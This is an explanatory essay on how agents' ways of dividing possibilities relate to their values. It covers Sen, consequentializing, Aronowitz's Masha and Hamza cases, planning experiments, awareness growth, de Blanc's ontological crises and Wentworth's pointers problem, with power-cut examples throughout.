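Annapurna is equally kind in all three cases, but whom she helps depends on which fact she knows. Sen uses the term "informational basis" for the facts that a principle's judgments directly depend on. A principle based only on incomes has to rank two situations equally if everyone has the same income in both, even if someone is seriously ill in only one of them.

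A state abstraction that keeps income and drops health has the same effect as the income principle. Someone who adopts that principle has presumably decided that illness doesn't matter in itself, but a database may have a field for income and none for health only because nobody thought of adding one. A program that uses the database will still ignore Rogini's illness.

More precise information about happiness would not help Rogini. She is used to hardship and bears her illness cheerfully, so even a perfect measure would put Bishanno ahead of her. An electricity company that measured customers' distress during power cuts could similarly underestimate the needs of a ventilator user who never complains. Including every relevant kind of fact would avoid this mistake, but Annapurna would still have to decide how much weight to give poverty, unhappiness and illness.

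### Turning moral theories into rankings

If descriptions of outcomes can include politeness and regret, they can also include broken promises and violated rights. Some philosophers conclude that almost any moral theory can take the form of consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, does this by ranking outcomes according to whatever a rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right.

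A description of an outcome can include whether someone broke a promise, and if breaking promises is wrong, an outcome with a broken promise ranks lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case where this isn't enough. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises seem worse than one, so under this ranking Abe should break his. Many people think he should keep it. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking vary from person to person, so that Abe ranks his own broken promise below two broken promises by others.

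Some philosophers do this to keep what they find attractive in consequentialism without its most unwelcome conclusions, and others do it to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Seth Lazar does it for a practical reason, to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. A designer who has to turn such rules into a reward function is in a similar position.

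With a fine enough description of outcomes, a designer can make a reward express a rule by ranking the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. But this works only if the designer already knows which acts are permissible. A power company that had promised never to cut off ventilator users could include "the company broke its promise" in its description of outcomes and rank those outcomes lower. The reward would then express the rule, but the finer description would not help anyone work out whether the promise should have exceptions.

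Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the project has limits. Brown treats outcomes as whole possible worlds. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked worlds available. This is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which worlds it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
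- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Each of these conditions rules out some familiar theories. A theory on which Abe should keep his own promise, even if others then break theirs, violates agent neutrality. A theory on which violating rights is always wrong fails the second condition if people sometimes can't avoid violating a right. The third condition rules out "satisficing" theories, on which an option only has to be good enough, such as a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available.

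| Option | Well-being | If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are available | If w₁, w₂ and w₄ are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Right | Right |
| w₂ | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| w₃ | 120 | Right | – |
| w₄ | 60 | – | Wrong |

When w₃ is available, an option needs at least 96 to be right, so w₁ is right and w₂ is not. The threshold drops to 80 without w₃, which makes both right. No single ranking can put w₁ strictly above w₂ in the first choice and level with it in the second.

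These worlds are already as detailed as possible, so lack of detail doesn't cause the failures. A consequentializer could let the ranking vary by person or menu, as in Abe's case. Brown replies that many rankings would then fit the same theory equally well, so there would no longer be a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. Others defend consequentializing by arguing that theories with moral dilemmas are implausible anyway, or by allowing cyclic rankings.

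Brown also assumes that different people can face a choice between the same worlds, and admits that this is unrealistic. If a world includes who is choosing and what they refused, it can come up in only one choice, so agent neutrality and dominance never apply. Theories with dilemmas would still fail. The others would pass, but only through the kind of finer description that made Maurice's preferences consistent, and the ranking would be a list of the theory's verdicts. Brown thinks the limits are good news for consequentialism, because a view compatible with every moral theory would have no content.

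### Which properties matter, and how much

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) offer an alternative that does not build the whole situation into each outcome. They represent a moral theory by which properties matter in each context and how sets of those properties weigh against each other. A context is a situation in which someone has to choose, including the options available. Properties come in three kinds, illustrated here with the power cut.

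| Kind of property | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option property | The option alone | Stops a ventilator |
| Context property | The situation alone | At least one harmless option is available |
| Relational property | Both | Does more harm than another available option |

Let N(x, K) be the set of properties of option x that matter in context K. Then x is right if N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every option y available in K.

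Dietrich and List apply this to another of Sen's examples, in which a polite guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. When the plate holds a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. When the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. No ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because it would have to place the small piece both level with the medium one and above it. A single relational property, "is the biggest piece available", is enough to explain both results, since the guest may take any piece that lacks it. The pieces don't need to be redescribed.

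Dietrich and List (2015), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, use the same structure to explain how people choose, but replace the properties that matter morally with those that motivate the person. Schwarz points out that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so a realistic model has to describe the alternatives more finely somehow. On Schwarz's reading, Dietrich and List do this by dividing each fine-grained alternative into a coarse option and a context.

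Their structure separates two ways a utility could fail a ventilator user. Suppose two utilities know that the user is in A, where a cut costs 10, compared with 12 in B. The first doesn't treat "stops a ventilator" as a property that matters. The second does, but adds a penalty of only 1, so both cut A. If the cost of cutting B falls to 10.5, the second switches to B and spares the user, while the first still cuts A.

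For Dietrich and List, a moral theory includes both the properties that matter and their weights. This gives some support to the idea that an agent's way of dividing possibilities belongs to its values. But the distinctions a model records need not match the properties that matter to the agent. A model could record the colour of every building in the district without this ever affecting a decision, and engineers may care about ventilator users whom their model does not record.

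Philosophers also disagree about whether the distinction between properties and weights matters when it makes no difference to conduct. Dreier thinks the difference between two moral theories matters little if they give the same verdict on every act. On that view, if two utilities would lead an agent to make the same cuts in every possible situation, it is pointless to ask whether their fault lies in the properties they include or in the weights they give them. Dietrich and List think the question is worth asking, because a moral theory should explain why an act is right as well as identify which acts are right.

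## Is an agent's way of dividing possibilities part of its values?

While Dietrich and List describe moral theories, Aronowitz defends the constitution claim about people, arguing that how they divide up possibilities is part of what they value. The main example is a woman called Masha.

Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept Jewish law, which forbids mixing meat with dairy. She later became an atheist and now says such rules don't matter. Her feelings and choices fit her new beliefs. But she still plans her week around the Sabbath, thinks of each day as starting at sunset, and decides on lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha values a secular life but still values parts of her old one, because the old values survive in how she divides up her options.

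The question she asks can change what she eats. Suppose she can choose from four dishes, with these invented scores for how much she would enjoy each.

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | Lamb curry (9) | Chicken soup (3) |
| Dairy | Paneer curry (7) | Macaroni cheese (6) |

She first picks the category she likes better on average, and then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", dairy averages 6.5 and meat 6, so she has the paneer curry. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 8 and mild 4.5, so she has the lamb curry, which she would enjoy more. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so this is an example of the influence claim. Aronowitz needs a further argument to show that the question itself is part of the agent's values.

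### The maze walker

The rival view is that an agent's values lie entirely in its rewards. An agent's way of dividing possibilities may then be evidence of its values, but it isn't one of them. Aronowitz calls this "mere reflection" and accepts that it is true of some agents, such as one built to walk through hedge mazes. The designer first fixes the reward, which is high for escaping and has a small penalty for travel time. Only then does the designer decide how the agent should represent the maze, perhaps as a grid of 100 by 100 squares, or as a three-dimensional scene without colour or texture. The best choice is the representation c with the highest value of representation:

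VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan the agent can make using c, U(π_c) is the expected utility of following that plan in the real maze, and C(c) measures the resources needed to use c, such as computing time. The agent makes the plan in the simplified maze but has to carry it out in the real one. A representation that leaves out a dead end may therefore score badly, even if the plan made with it escapes quickly in the simplified maze.

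The formula also applies to the power cut with one ventilator user. Recording the user's location changes the average cost from 10 + h/2 to 11, so if keeping the record costs 4 per shortage, it is worth having only when h is above 10. An observer who knows that the designer used the formula, and sees that the model records the location, can infer that h is above 10. But if the designer included the record only because a regulator required it, the observer can't infer anything about h from it.

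Aronowitz imagines three agents in the same mazes, one that trims the hedges, one that finds the way out and one that clears the paths. The first needs to represent the height of the hedges, the second only the layout, and the third the weight of the obstacles. Someone who saw the three representations could probably match them to the three jobs. But a representation won't always fit only one job, because different rewards can make the same representation best.

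The maze walker's reward is prior to its representation in two ways. It is causally prior because the designer chose the representation to serve the reward. It is informationally prior because someone who knows the reward, the mazes and the agent's limits knows all there is to know about which representation the agent will have. Aronowitz argues that if neither kind of priority holds in people, we no longer have good reason to think that the way they divide possibilities merely reflects their values.

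### Planning a route

People fit their representations to their goals to some extent. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the same formula, taking the cost C(c) to be the number of obstacles a person bears in mind. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 on-screen mazes with seven obstacles in each, and after every maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The paper's model evaluated all 128 combinations of obstacles that a planner could include, and gave each obstacle a probability of being included. People's rated awareness of an obstacle rose by about 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability.

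An obstacle far from the best route can still matter to a plan, for instance by blocking a short cut. Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles like this. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one in each pair had been in the maze the person had just finished. The model predicted how accurate and how confident people's answers were.

People might remember whatever they look at or pass on the way, so Ho and colleagues also tested two groups who did no planning. One group of 88 looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and another 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers. In another version of the experiment, people had to uncover the obstacles with the mouse, and they were more likely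 to uncover the ones the model included.

These results are good evidence that people leave out what their goal doesn't require. They are weaker evidence about Masha, because the experimenters set the goal and the mazes were new, so participants brought no old values to them. The model's simplified mazes also have the same states and actions as the full ones and leave out only the effects of some obstacles, which is similar to merging states but not the same.

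Even in a maze, the goal isn't the only influence on which obstacles people notice. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses these data and reports a new eye-tracking experiment. People who were more aware of one obstacle tended to be more aware of its neighbours too, even those that didn't matter to the route. People also came closer to the model's ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the screen. Their attention seems to spread to whatever is near the thing they need. This spread clearly departs from the goal, but it doesn't mean that people value an obstacle for being next to another one.

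### Language, culture and memory

Aronowitz's evidence that human divisions have other sources comes mainly from research on how people split experience into events. Almost everyone puts some boundaries in the same places, such as between what happens indoors and outdoors. Other boundaries depend on a person's culture or on what surprises them.

Language may be one of the cultural influences. German speakers usually describe a movement with a single verb, while French speakers tend to add a verb when the direction changes. Flecken, in *Event construal in L1 and L2*, gives the example of a ball that "rolls down the stairs" in German but "rolls and descends the stairs" in French. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), in *Event segmentation*, tested whether the two groups also divide events differently when they aren't talking. In their first experiment, people described short clips of something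 moving along a path, with or without a change of direction. French speakers were more likely to use more than one assertion, but only when the direction changed. In the second experiment, new groups watched the clips and pressed a button whenever they thought one activity had ended and another begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it at least once, again only when the direction changed.

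Lee, Ünal and Papafragou (2024) later compared English and Turkish in *Forming Event Units in Language and Cognition* and did not find this kind of effect. Turkish speakers often use one clause for where someone goes and another for how, as in "the woman entered the phone booth while running". The researchers confirmed this difference in speech, then gave other people two tasks without speech.

| Task | English speakers | Turkish speakers |
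|---|---|---|
| Described the clip in more than one clause | 6.6% | 64% |
| Pressed the button at least once during the clip | 44% | 50% |
| Chose a picture of two events over a picture of one | 66% | 65% |

Only the first difference is reliable. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since the French and German clips showed a visible turn, while in the other clips the woman ran and entered at the same time. But Lee and colleagues doubt that language shapes how people divide events when they are not preparing to speak.

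Even if the French result is right, it would be hard to name anything that French speakers value more than German speakers do because French speakers treat a turn as a new event. The result supports Aronowitz's claim that divisions have sources other than current rewards, but it does little to show that those sources build values into the divisions.

Another of Aronowitz's examples is closer to values. The philosopher Charles Mills described "white ignorance", in which white people neglect the situation and history of people who aren't white, partly by keeping their attention away from the relevant events and questions. Someone may sincerely favour equal treatment yet never ask how a policy would affect Black residents. Here it is more natural to say that the person's failure to draw this distinction shows something about what they care about. A defender of the rival view could reply that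 people who keep their attention away from something have a motive, such as comfort, and that this motive is an ordinary reward.

Masha's case also depends on the claim that values people have given up can persist in how they divide possibilities. Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested this. It is plausible because people store event boundaries in long-term memory, and memories don't always change promptly when new information arrives. Rebuilding the divisions after each change of mind would also take a lot of work, which would be wasted if the person later changed back.

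### A value or a habit?

Aronowitz concludes that in people, reward is neither causally nor informationally prior to how they divide possibilities, and that the best explanation is that these divisions are part of their valuing. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because a thing can carry information about a value without being a value. For example, a street that follows the line of a demolished city wall shows where the wall stood but doesn't protect the city. Masha's question may likewise only show what she used to value.

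Some evidence supports an explanation based on habit. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people could choose between different kinds of simplified representation. Their good choices, mistakes and reaction times fit a model in which people avoid complicated representations and the effort of switching from one representation to another.

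If we subtract the effort of switching from the value of a new representation, we can explain why Masha keeps asking "meat or dairy?" without assuming she has religious values. Asking about spice would raise the value of her lunch from 7 to 9, but if switching takes effort equivalent to 3 points, she will keep her old question today. This explains one lunch better than ten years of them, since she would make the effort once and could benefit every day. She may still keep the old question for years, though, if she never finds out that another would serve her better.

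Aronowitz could answer that this explanation still appeals to Masha's past, because her current rewards and costs don't determine which question she started with. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks current rewards explain everything about how she plans, but it doesn't show that her past left her with a value. Aronowitz sets aside arbitrary influences, such as using a nursery rhyme to pick between two equally good divisions, and a former believer's question isn't arbitrary. But an influence can be non-arbitrary without being a value. For example, a person can divide time into weeks because everyone else does, without valuing weeks.

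### Seeing and caring

Moral philosophers connected attention with values long before anyone described the connection in terms of states and rewards. Iris Murdoch, for example, said that people can choose only within the world they can see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, many British philosophers of the 1950s assumed that everyone lives in the same world of facts and then adds values to it. Murdoch rejected this and held that morality goes on all the time, not only when someone faces a choice.

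In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, rude and childish, but always treats her politely. M then suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, and makes an effort to look again. She comes to see D as spontaneous and youthful. M's behaviour towards D never changes, and D may even have moved away or died by then. Murdoch thinks M has still done something morally important.

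This supports Aronowitz's view that we can judge people by the distinctions they draw. But M's change counts as an improvement because her new view of D is more accurate, whereas "meat or dairy?" is neither more nor less accurate than "spicy or mild?" We also judge people for failures that don't reflect their values. A driver who forgets to check the mirror deserves criticism even if he cares a lot about cyclists.

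Barbara Herman, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need such distinctions before they can apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. They must first know which features of the situation belong in the principle. Herman argues that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up and use them to notice features that need moral attention, such as the fact that an action would injure someone. They must still judge what to do. An engineer who had learned the rules would notice that a power cut could stop a ventilator, and would then have to judge whether the cut was justified. Tsu defends the opposing view, particularism, which holds that people can perceive what matters morally without relying on rules.

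For Herman, then, a moral agent needs the right distinctions before weighing anything, so having them is part of moral competence. But it seems possible to have them and not care, as with a torturer who knows exactly what hurts, and if so, the distinctions are not themselves values.

Jeffrey Seidman's view is closest to that of Aronowitz, who cites his work in support. Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, starts from the fact that nobody can consider every course of action. He argues that caring helps narrow the options, because a person who cares about something is disposed to exclude any action they believe is incompatible with it. His example is someone who cares about the survival of Tibetan culture but thinks they can do nothing to help. While looking for work, this person learns of a job at a public relations firm that defends the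 Chinese government's policy in Tibet. They would normally rule it out without weighing the salary. If they had no tendency to rule it out, we would conclude that they didn't care about Tibetan culture after all.

Seidman regards this tendency as part of what caring is, though it can give way when concerns conflict. For example, a parent who cares about both work and family will often have to act against one of them. Caring requires the tendency, but a person may also have it for another reason. Seidman contrasts caring with phobias, which also keep options out of mind.

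Seidman's test seems to count against Aronowitz's reading of Masha. If she still cared about keeping meat and dairy apart, she would have at least some tendency to rule out a cheeseburger. If she will happily eat one, she doesn't care about the rule, even if she always begins by asking whether she wants meat or dairy. She could care about something else in her old life, such as her family's traditions, but we would need other evidence of that.

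### Hamza's windows

Aronowitz's second main case is a man whose divisions leave out a distinction that matters to his values. Hamza loves birds and always picks the option that helps them most. He is buying windows, and sorts them into single-pane and double-pane. Single-pane windows are on average a little worse for birds, so he orders double-pane, and the shop sends one of its double-pane sets. The coating matters far more, because birds can see some coatings and not others. Hamza knows this, but doesn't think of it when he plans.

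Suppose that double-pane windows kill an average of five birds a year and single-pane windows six, while windows with a visible coating kill one and those with a transparent coating ten. If Hamza chooses by the number of panes, the best he can expect is five dead birds a year, whereas he could expect only one if he chose by coating. Sorting by coating would be no harder, since it also gives him two options. Someone who knew only how he sorted the windows might guess that he cared about heating bills rather than birds.

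On the view that values lie in rewards, Hamza fully values birds but has set up his decision badly. Aronowitz says that he is ambivalent if he consistently fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, because his explicit values include caring about birds but the values reflected in how he divides possibilities do not.

Humeans would side with the first description. David Hume held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, so every action needs a desire as well as a belief. Humeans therefore separate what people want from how they take the world to be, and they would count Hamza's way of sorting windows as part of how he takes the world to be. Wanting to protect birds is roughly being disposed to do whatever one thinks will protect them. If someone mentions coatings and Hamza immediately changes his order, he already wanted to protect birds.

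For a single purchase, the Humean answer is more convincing. In one of Bond and colleagues' studies, 35% of students failed to list their most important objective, and it would be strange to call all of them ambivalent about it. Forgetting is too common, and too easily fixed with a reminder, to be a reliable sign of not caring.

Aronowitz's description is more plausible if the failure continues after repeated reminders. If Hamza heard about coatings every year, agreed each time that they mattered, and still sorted windows, and then glass doors and balconies, by price and insulation, his friends would start to doubt how much he cares. A Humean can doubt it too, because a strong desire normally directs attention to whatever would satisfy it. But the Humean would take his inattention as evidence that his desire is weaker than he thinks.

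The two views also differ on what Hamza should do. On the reward view, he should change how he sorts windows. Aronowitz says he could do that, bring his values into line by caring less about birds, or do some of each. Caring less about birds sounds wrong for Hamza, but Aronowitz has another case in mind. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who does, and he picks up his brother's habit of dividing the world in ways that reflect a concern for birds. Aronowitz thinks Zaid now has a reason to start caring about birds explicitly, because it is better for a person's values to be coherent. Aronowitz is not sure that readers will find this intuitive, but thinks it could help explain how people improve their values, and not just make them consistent.

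The idea is harder to accept in a less pleasant version of Zaid's case. Someone who grows up among bigots may pick up the habit of sorting neighbours by race, and later find that this doesn't fit a sincere belief in equality. By the same reasoning, this person has some reason to become a bigot. Aronowitz says only that such reasons need not be decisive, and allows us to judge a division by where it came from, so a knowledgeable brother's habit can count for more than a prejudiced family's. But then the strength of the reason depends mostly on the source of the division. Zaid may have good reason to care about birds because his brother taught him to notice them, whether or not Zaid already half values them.

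### Agents without limits

Aronowitz's argument does not apply to ideal agents. An agent that followed Jeffrey's partition-invariant theory would compare all four of Masha's dishes and choose the lamb curry, whichever question it asked first. The argument also does not apply to agents like the maze walker, whose designers derive the divisions from the reward.

A critic could use this concession against the thesis. If a "value" makes a difference only when its owner lacks the time to think, it looks more like a mistake caused by limits. If Hamza could consider all the windows, he would choose the right ones, and his supposed indifference to birds would disappear.

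Aronowitz can reply that to imagine Hamza without limits, we have to give him a set of values, and the critic gives this ideal Hamza only the real Hamza's explicit ones. If Hamza's way of dividing possibilities is also part of his values, a faithful idealisation would have to include some indifference to birds. So the concession doesn't refute the thesis, but it does make it harder to support, since the same limits that are supposed to put values into people's divisions also produce ordinary errors.

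### What would count as evidence?

Non-religious people who have worked in kosher kitchens could help to separate a habit from a value, because they have sorted food into meat and dairy for years without believing in the rule. A researcher could compare them with people who, like Masha, kept the rule sincerely and then gave it up. If both groups plan meals in the same way, practice is enough to explain the division. If only the former believers also extend it to unfamiliar foods, or feel uneasy when a cook ignores it, past belief has probably left more than a habit.

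It would also help to know what people will give up for a distinction. Masha could be offered a cheeseburger or a plain burger that costs slightly more. If she pays extra to keep meat and dairy apart, she still values the separation to some degree, though paying would be an explicit choice, which the reward view already covers. If she won't pay anything, and adopts the question "spicy or mild?" as soon as someone suggests it, "habit" seems the better description.

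The researcher could remind Hamza about coatings and then watch what he buys. One failure after a reminder would prove little, so the researcher would need a comparison, such as how often Hamza forgets equally complicated facts about price. If Hamza remembers the facts that save money but keeps forgetting the ones that save birds, poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

No such test would settle all of the disagreement. If Hamza forgot only the facts about birds, a Humean would say that his desire to protect them was weak, while Aronowitz would say that his way of dividing possibilities conflicted with that desire. They could agree about everything he will do and still disagree about whether caring less about birds would be a way to fix what is wrong.

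## What happens to an agent's values when its division of the world changes?

Masha's values changed while her way of dividing possibilities stayed the same, but the reverse can also happen. A program that replaces its model of the world with a better one may end up with states that its objective doesn't cover.

Suppose a utility company assigns a score of 10 to each district that is supplied with power and 0 to each that is cut off. It then learns that a supplied district gets full voltage with probability 0.9 and a voltage too low to run a ventilator with probability 0.1. The state "supplied" has now been split into two states, and the company has no score for either.

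If the old score was an average over the two, the new scores a for full voltage and b for low voltage must satisfy 0.9a + 0.1b = 10. Scores of 10 and 10, 11 and 1, or 9 and 19 all satisfy this, but the last pair would make the company prefer low voltage. The choice of scores matters once the company can affect the voltage. For example, in a shortage it might be able to either cut off district A and supply B in full, or run both districts at low voltage.

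| Score for full voltage | Score for low voltage | Total if it cuts A | Total if both get low voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 | 38 |

The old objective doesn't favour any row over the others, nor does it require the company to preserve the average. Whoever wrote the 10 may have been picturing a district at full voltage. If so, full voltage should keep its 10, and the score for low voltage is still undecided.

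### Translating an objective

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what exists. In one example, an agent that believes in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, there may no longer be any clearly defined atoms for its goal to refer to.

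A designer could avoid the problem by defining the objective over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world itself and an agent might manipulate its readings.

He works instead with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. The old and new models have different states, but he can compare them because they have the same actions and readings.

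The aim is to find a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o),

where the sum is over the old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

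De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers there are five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and sent the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with probability about one half. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

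If the agent had instead wanted to be on the second square from the left, perhaps because it had a charging point, the same map would give the middle square a utility of about 0.5, even though standing next to a charging point isn't half as good as standing at one.

For the company, the translation depends on what its sensors detect. If they show only whether current is flowing, and both voltages respond to the switches in the same way, the map will send both to "supplied" and each will score 10. If low voltage sets off the same alarm as a power cut, the map may send it mostly to "cut off", with a score near 0. The effect on a ventilator user matters to the translation only if it changes a sensor reading or a later state.

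The new utilities are also weighted averages of the old ones, so no new state can be worse than the worst old state. If the company discovers that a voltage surge can set houses on fire, the surge can't score below an ordinary power cut, which scores 0.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. The method takes too much computation for large models and doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change. The search also settled on several different maps depending on its random starting point, so chance could affect an agent's new objective.

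### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Decision theorists have studied similar changes, mainly as a question about belief. In standard Bayesian learning, new information rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models what happens when people discover possibilities they had never considered. In one of its examples, Europeans learned after the discovery of the New World that sex could lead to syphilis.

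In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number of states to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead increases it from 4 to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

Karni and Vierø's rule is that when an agent learns of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratios. Suppose a company thinks the next shortage will come from a heatwave (probability 2/3) or a plant failure (1/3), and then somebody mentions cyberattacks. If the company gives a cyberattack 10%, the other two should get 60% and 30%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

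Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. Suppose your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends, so the ratio of the two probabilities has changed.

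The surprise party is an expansion, which adds a possibility alongside the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule also fails for refinements, which split old possibilities, as in the voltage case. In their example, someone wondering whether the foreign-language film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy realises that the language could be easy or difficult. They know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so they expect easy language. Because they associate easy language with thrillers, they now think a thriller is more likely than they did before.

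A defender of the rule could say that these people first become aware of a possibility, keeping the ratios fixed, and then revise their beliefs in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning, and that splitting the change in two is just a way to save the rule. They conclude that no general principle determines which beliefs should stay fixed when awareness grows.

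*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents two cases that look identical when written down but call for different responses. The final percentages here are illustrative.

| | Singing in the shower of a shared flat | Tossing a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities at first | The landlord (50%) or Bob, a tenant (50%) | Heads (50%) or tails, showing a lion (50%) |
| New possibility | A second tenant | Tails, showing Stonehenge |
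| Sensible response | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, second tenant 20% | Heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises. In the coin example, heads and tails stay equally likely, so the chance of a lion falls. The starting probabilities have the same structure in both examples, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers.

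Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. For example, a second tenant would astonish someone who knew the flat well, but not someone visiting a communal house for the first time. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes instead that we need a theory of how people revise the set of possibilities before we can say how their beliefs should extend to the revised set.

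### What these theories imply about utilities

Karni and Vierø assume that discoveries don't change how people rank gambles over the old consequences. The old consequences therefore keep their utilities, and a new one can have any utility. In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of them to others.

The voltage case doesn't fit easily into Karni and Vierø's model, where new acts can split states but not consequences. To apply the model, the company first has to decide that "supplied" always meant full voltage and that low voltage is a new consequence. Full voltage then keeps its score of 10, and low voltage can have any score. De Blanc's method gives both voltages a 10 if the sensors read the same for each. Preserving the average allows 11 for full voltage and 1 for low, among other pairs. All three approaches are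 faithful to the old objective.

Mahtani's argument seems to apply to values too. Two engineers might both give "supplied" a score of 10. When they hear about the low voltage, one says that a home where a ventilator won't run was never supplied in the sense she meant. The other only wanted to avoid complaints about the lights going out, and the lights are still on. Their old scores were identical, but each engineer already had an attitude that determines the new scores. A program that contains only the number 10 has no such attitude, so it would need more information about what the engineer wanted.

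### The pointers problem

Learning what someone wants raises a similar difficulty, but between the models of two different agents. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe. Statisticians call these latent variables. For example, we want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us.

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. The person gives a low rank to other worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI may conclude that this person prefers genocides to stay hidden. Watching what people do also has limits, because people can value the happiness of strangers whom their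 choices will never affect.

The AI therefore has to work with the latent variable itself, such as whether the killing happened. But that variable belongs to the person's model, which may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, though ghosts probably don't exist. The AI may predict poorly if it plans with the person's model, but the things the person values may not be defined in its own. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model. Posts on AI alignment were still citing it in 2026.

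When something a person values has no match in the new division of the world, the right response may depend on the person. One former believer in ghosts might decide that what mattered was honouring the dead, and another might stop caring about the subject. An AI that applied a general method for translating values would make that decision for both of them.

### When a concept survives translation

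Some concepts do carry over, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The theorem involves three conditions:

- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each model, the latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. For someone who knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
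- Redundancy: Alice's latent variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

Redundancy is enough because X₁ and X₂ both carry the information in Alice's variable, so Bob's variable, which accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, must carry it too. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

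Temperature is one of their examples. We can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the details of this one. The voltage in a district could work the same way. Suppose the district has a voltmeter at each end. Either one shows whether the supply is at full or low voltage, and their small errors are unrelated. Any model that predicts both readings and explains the connection between them then has enough information to recover "low voltage", even if it has no variable with that name.

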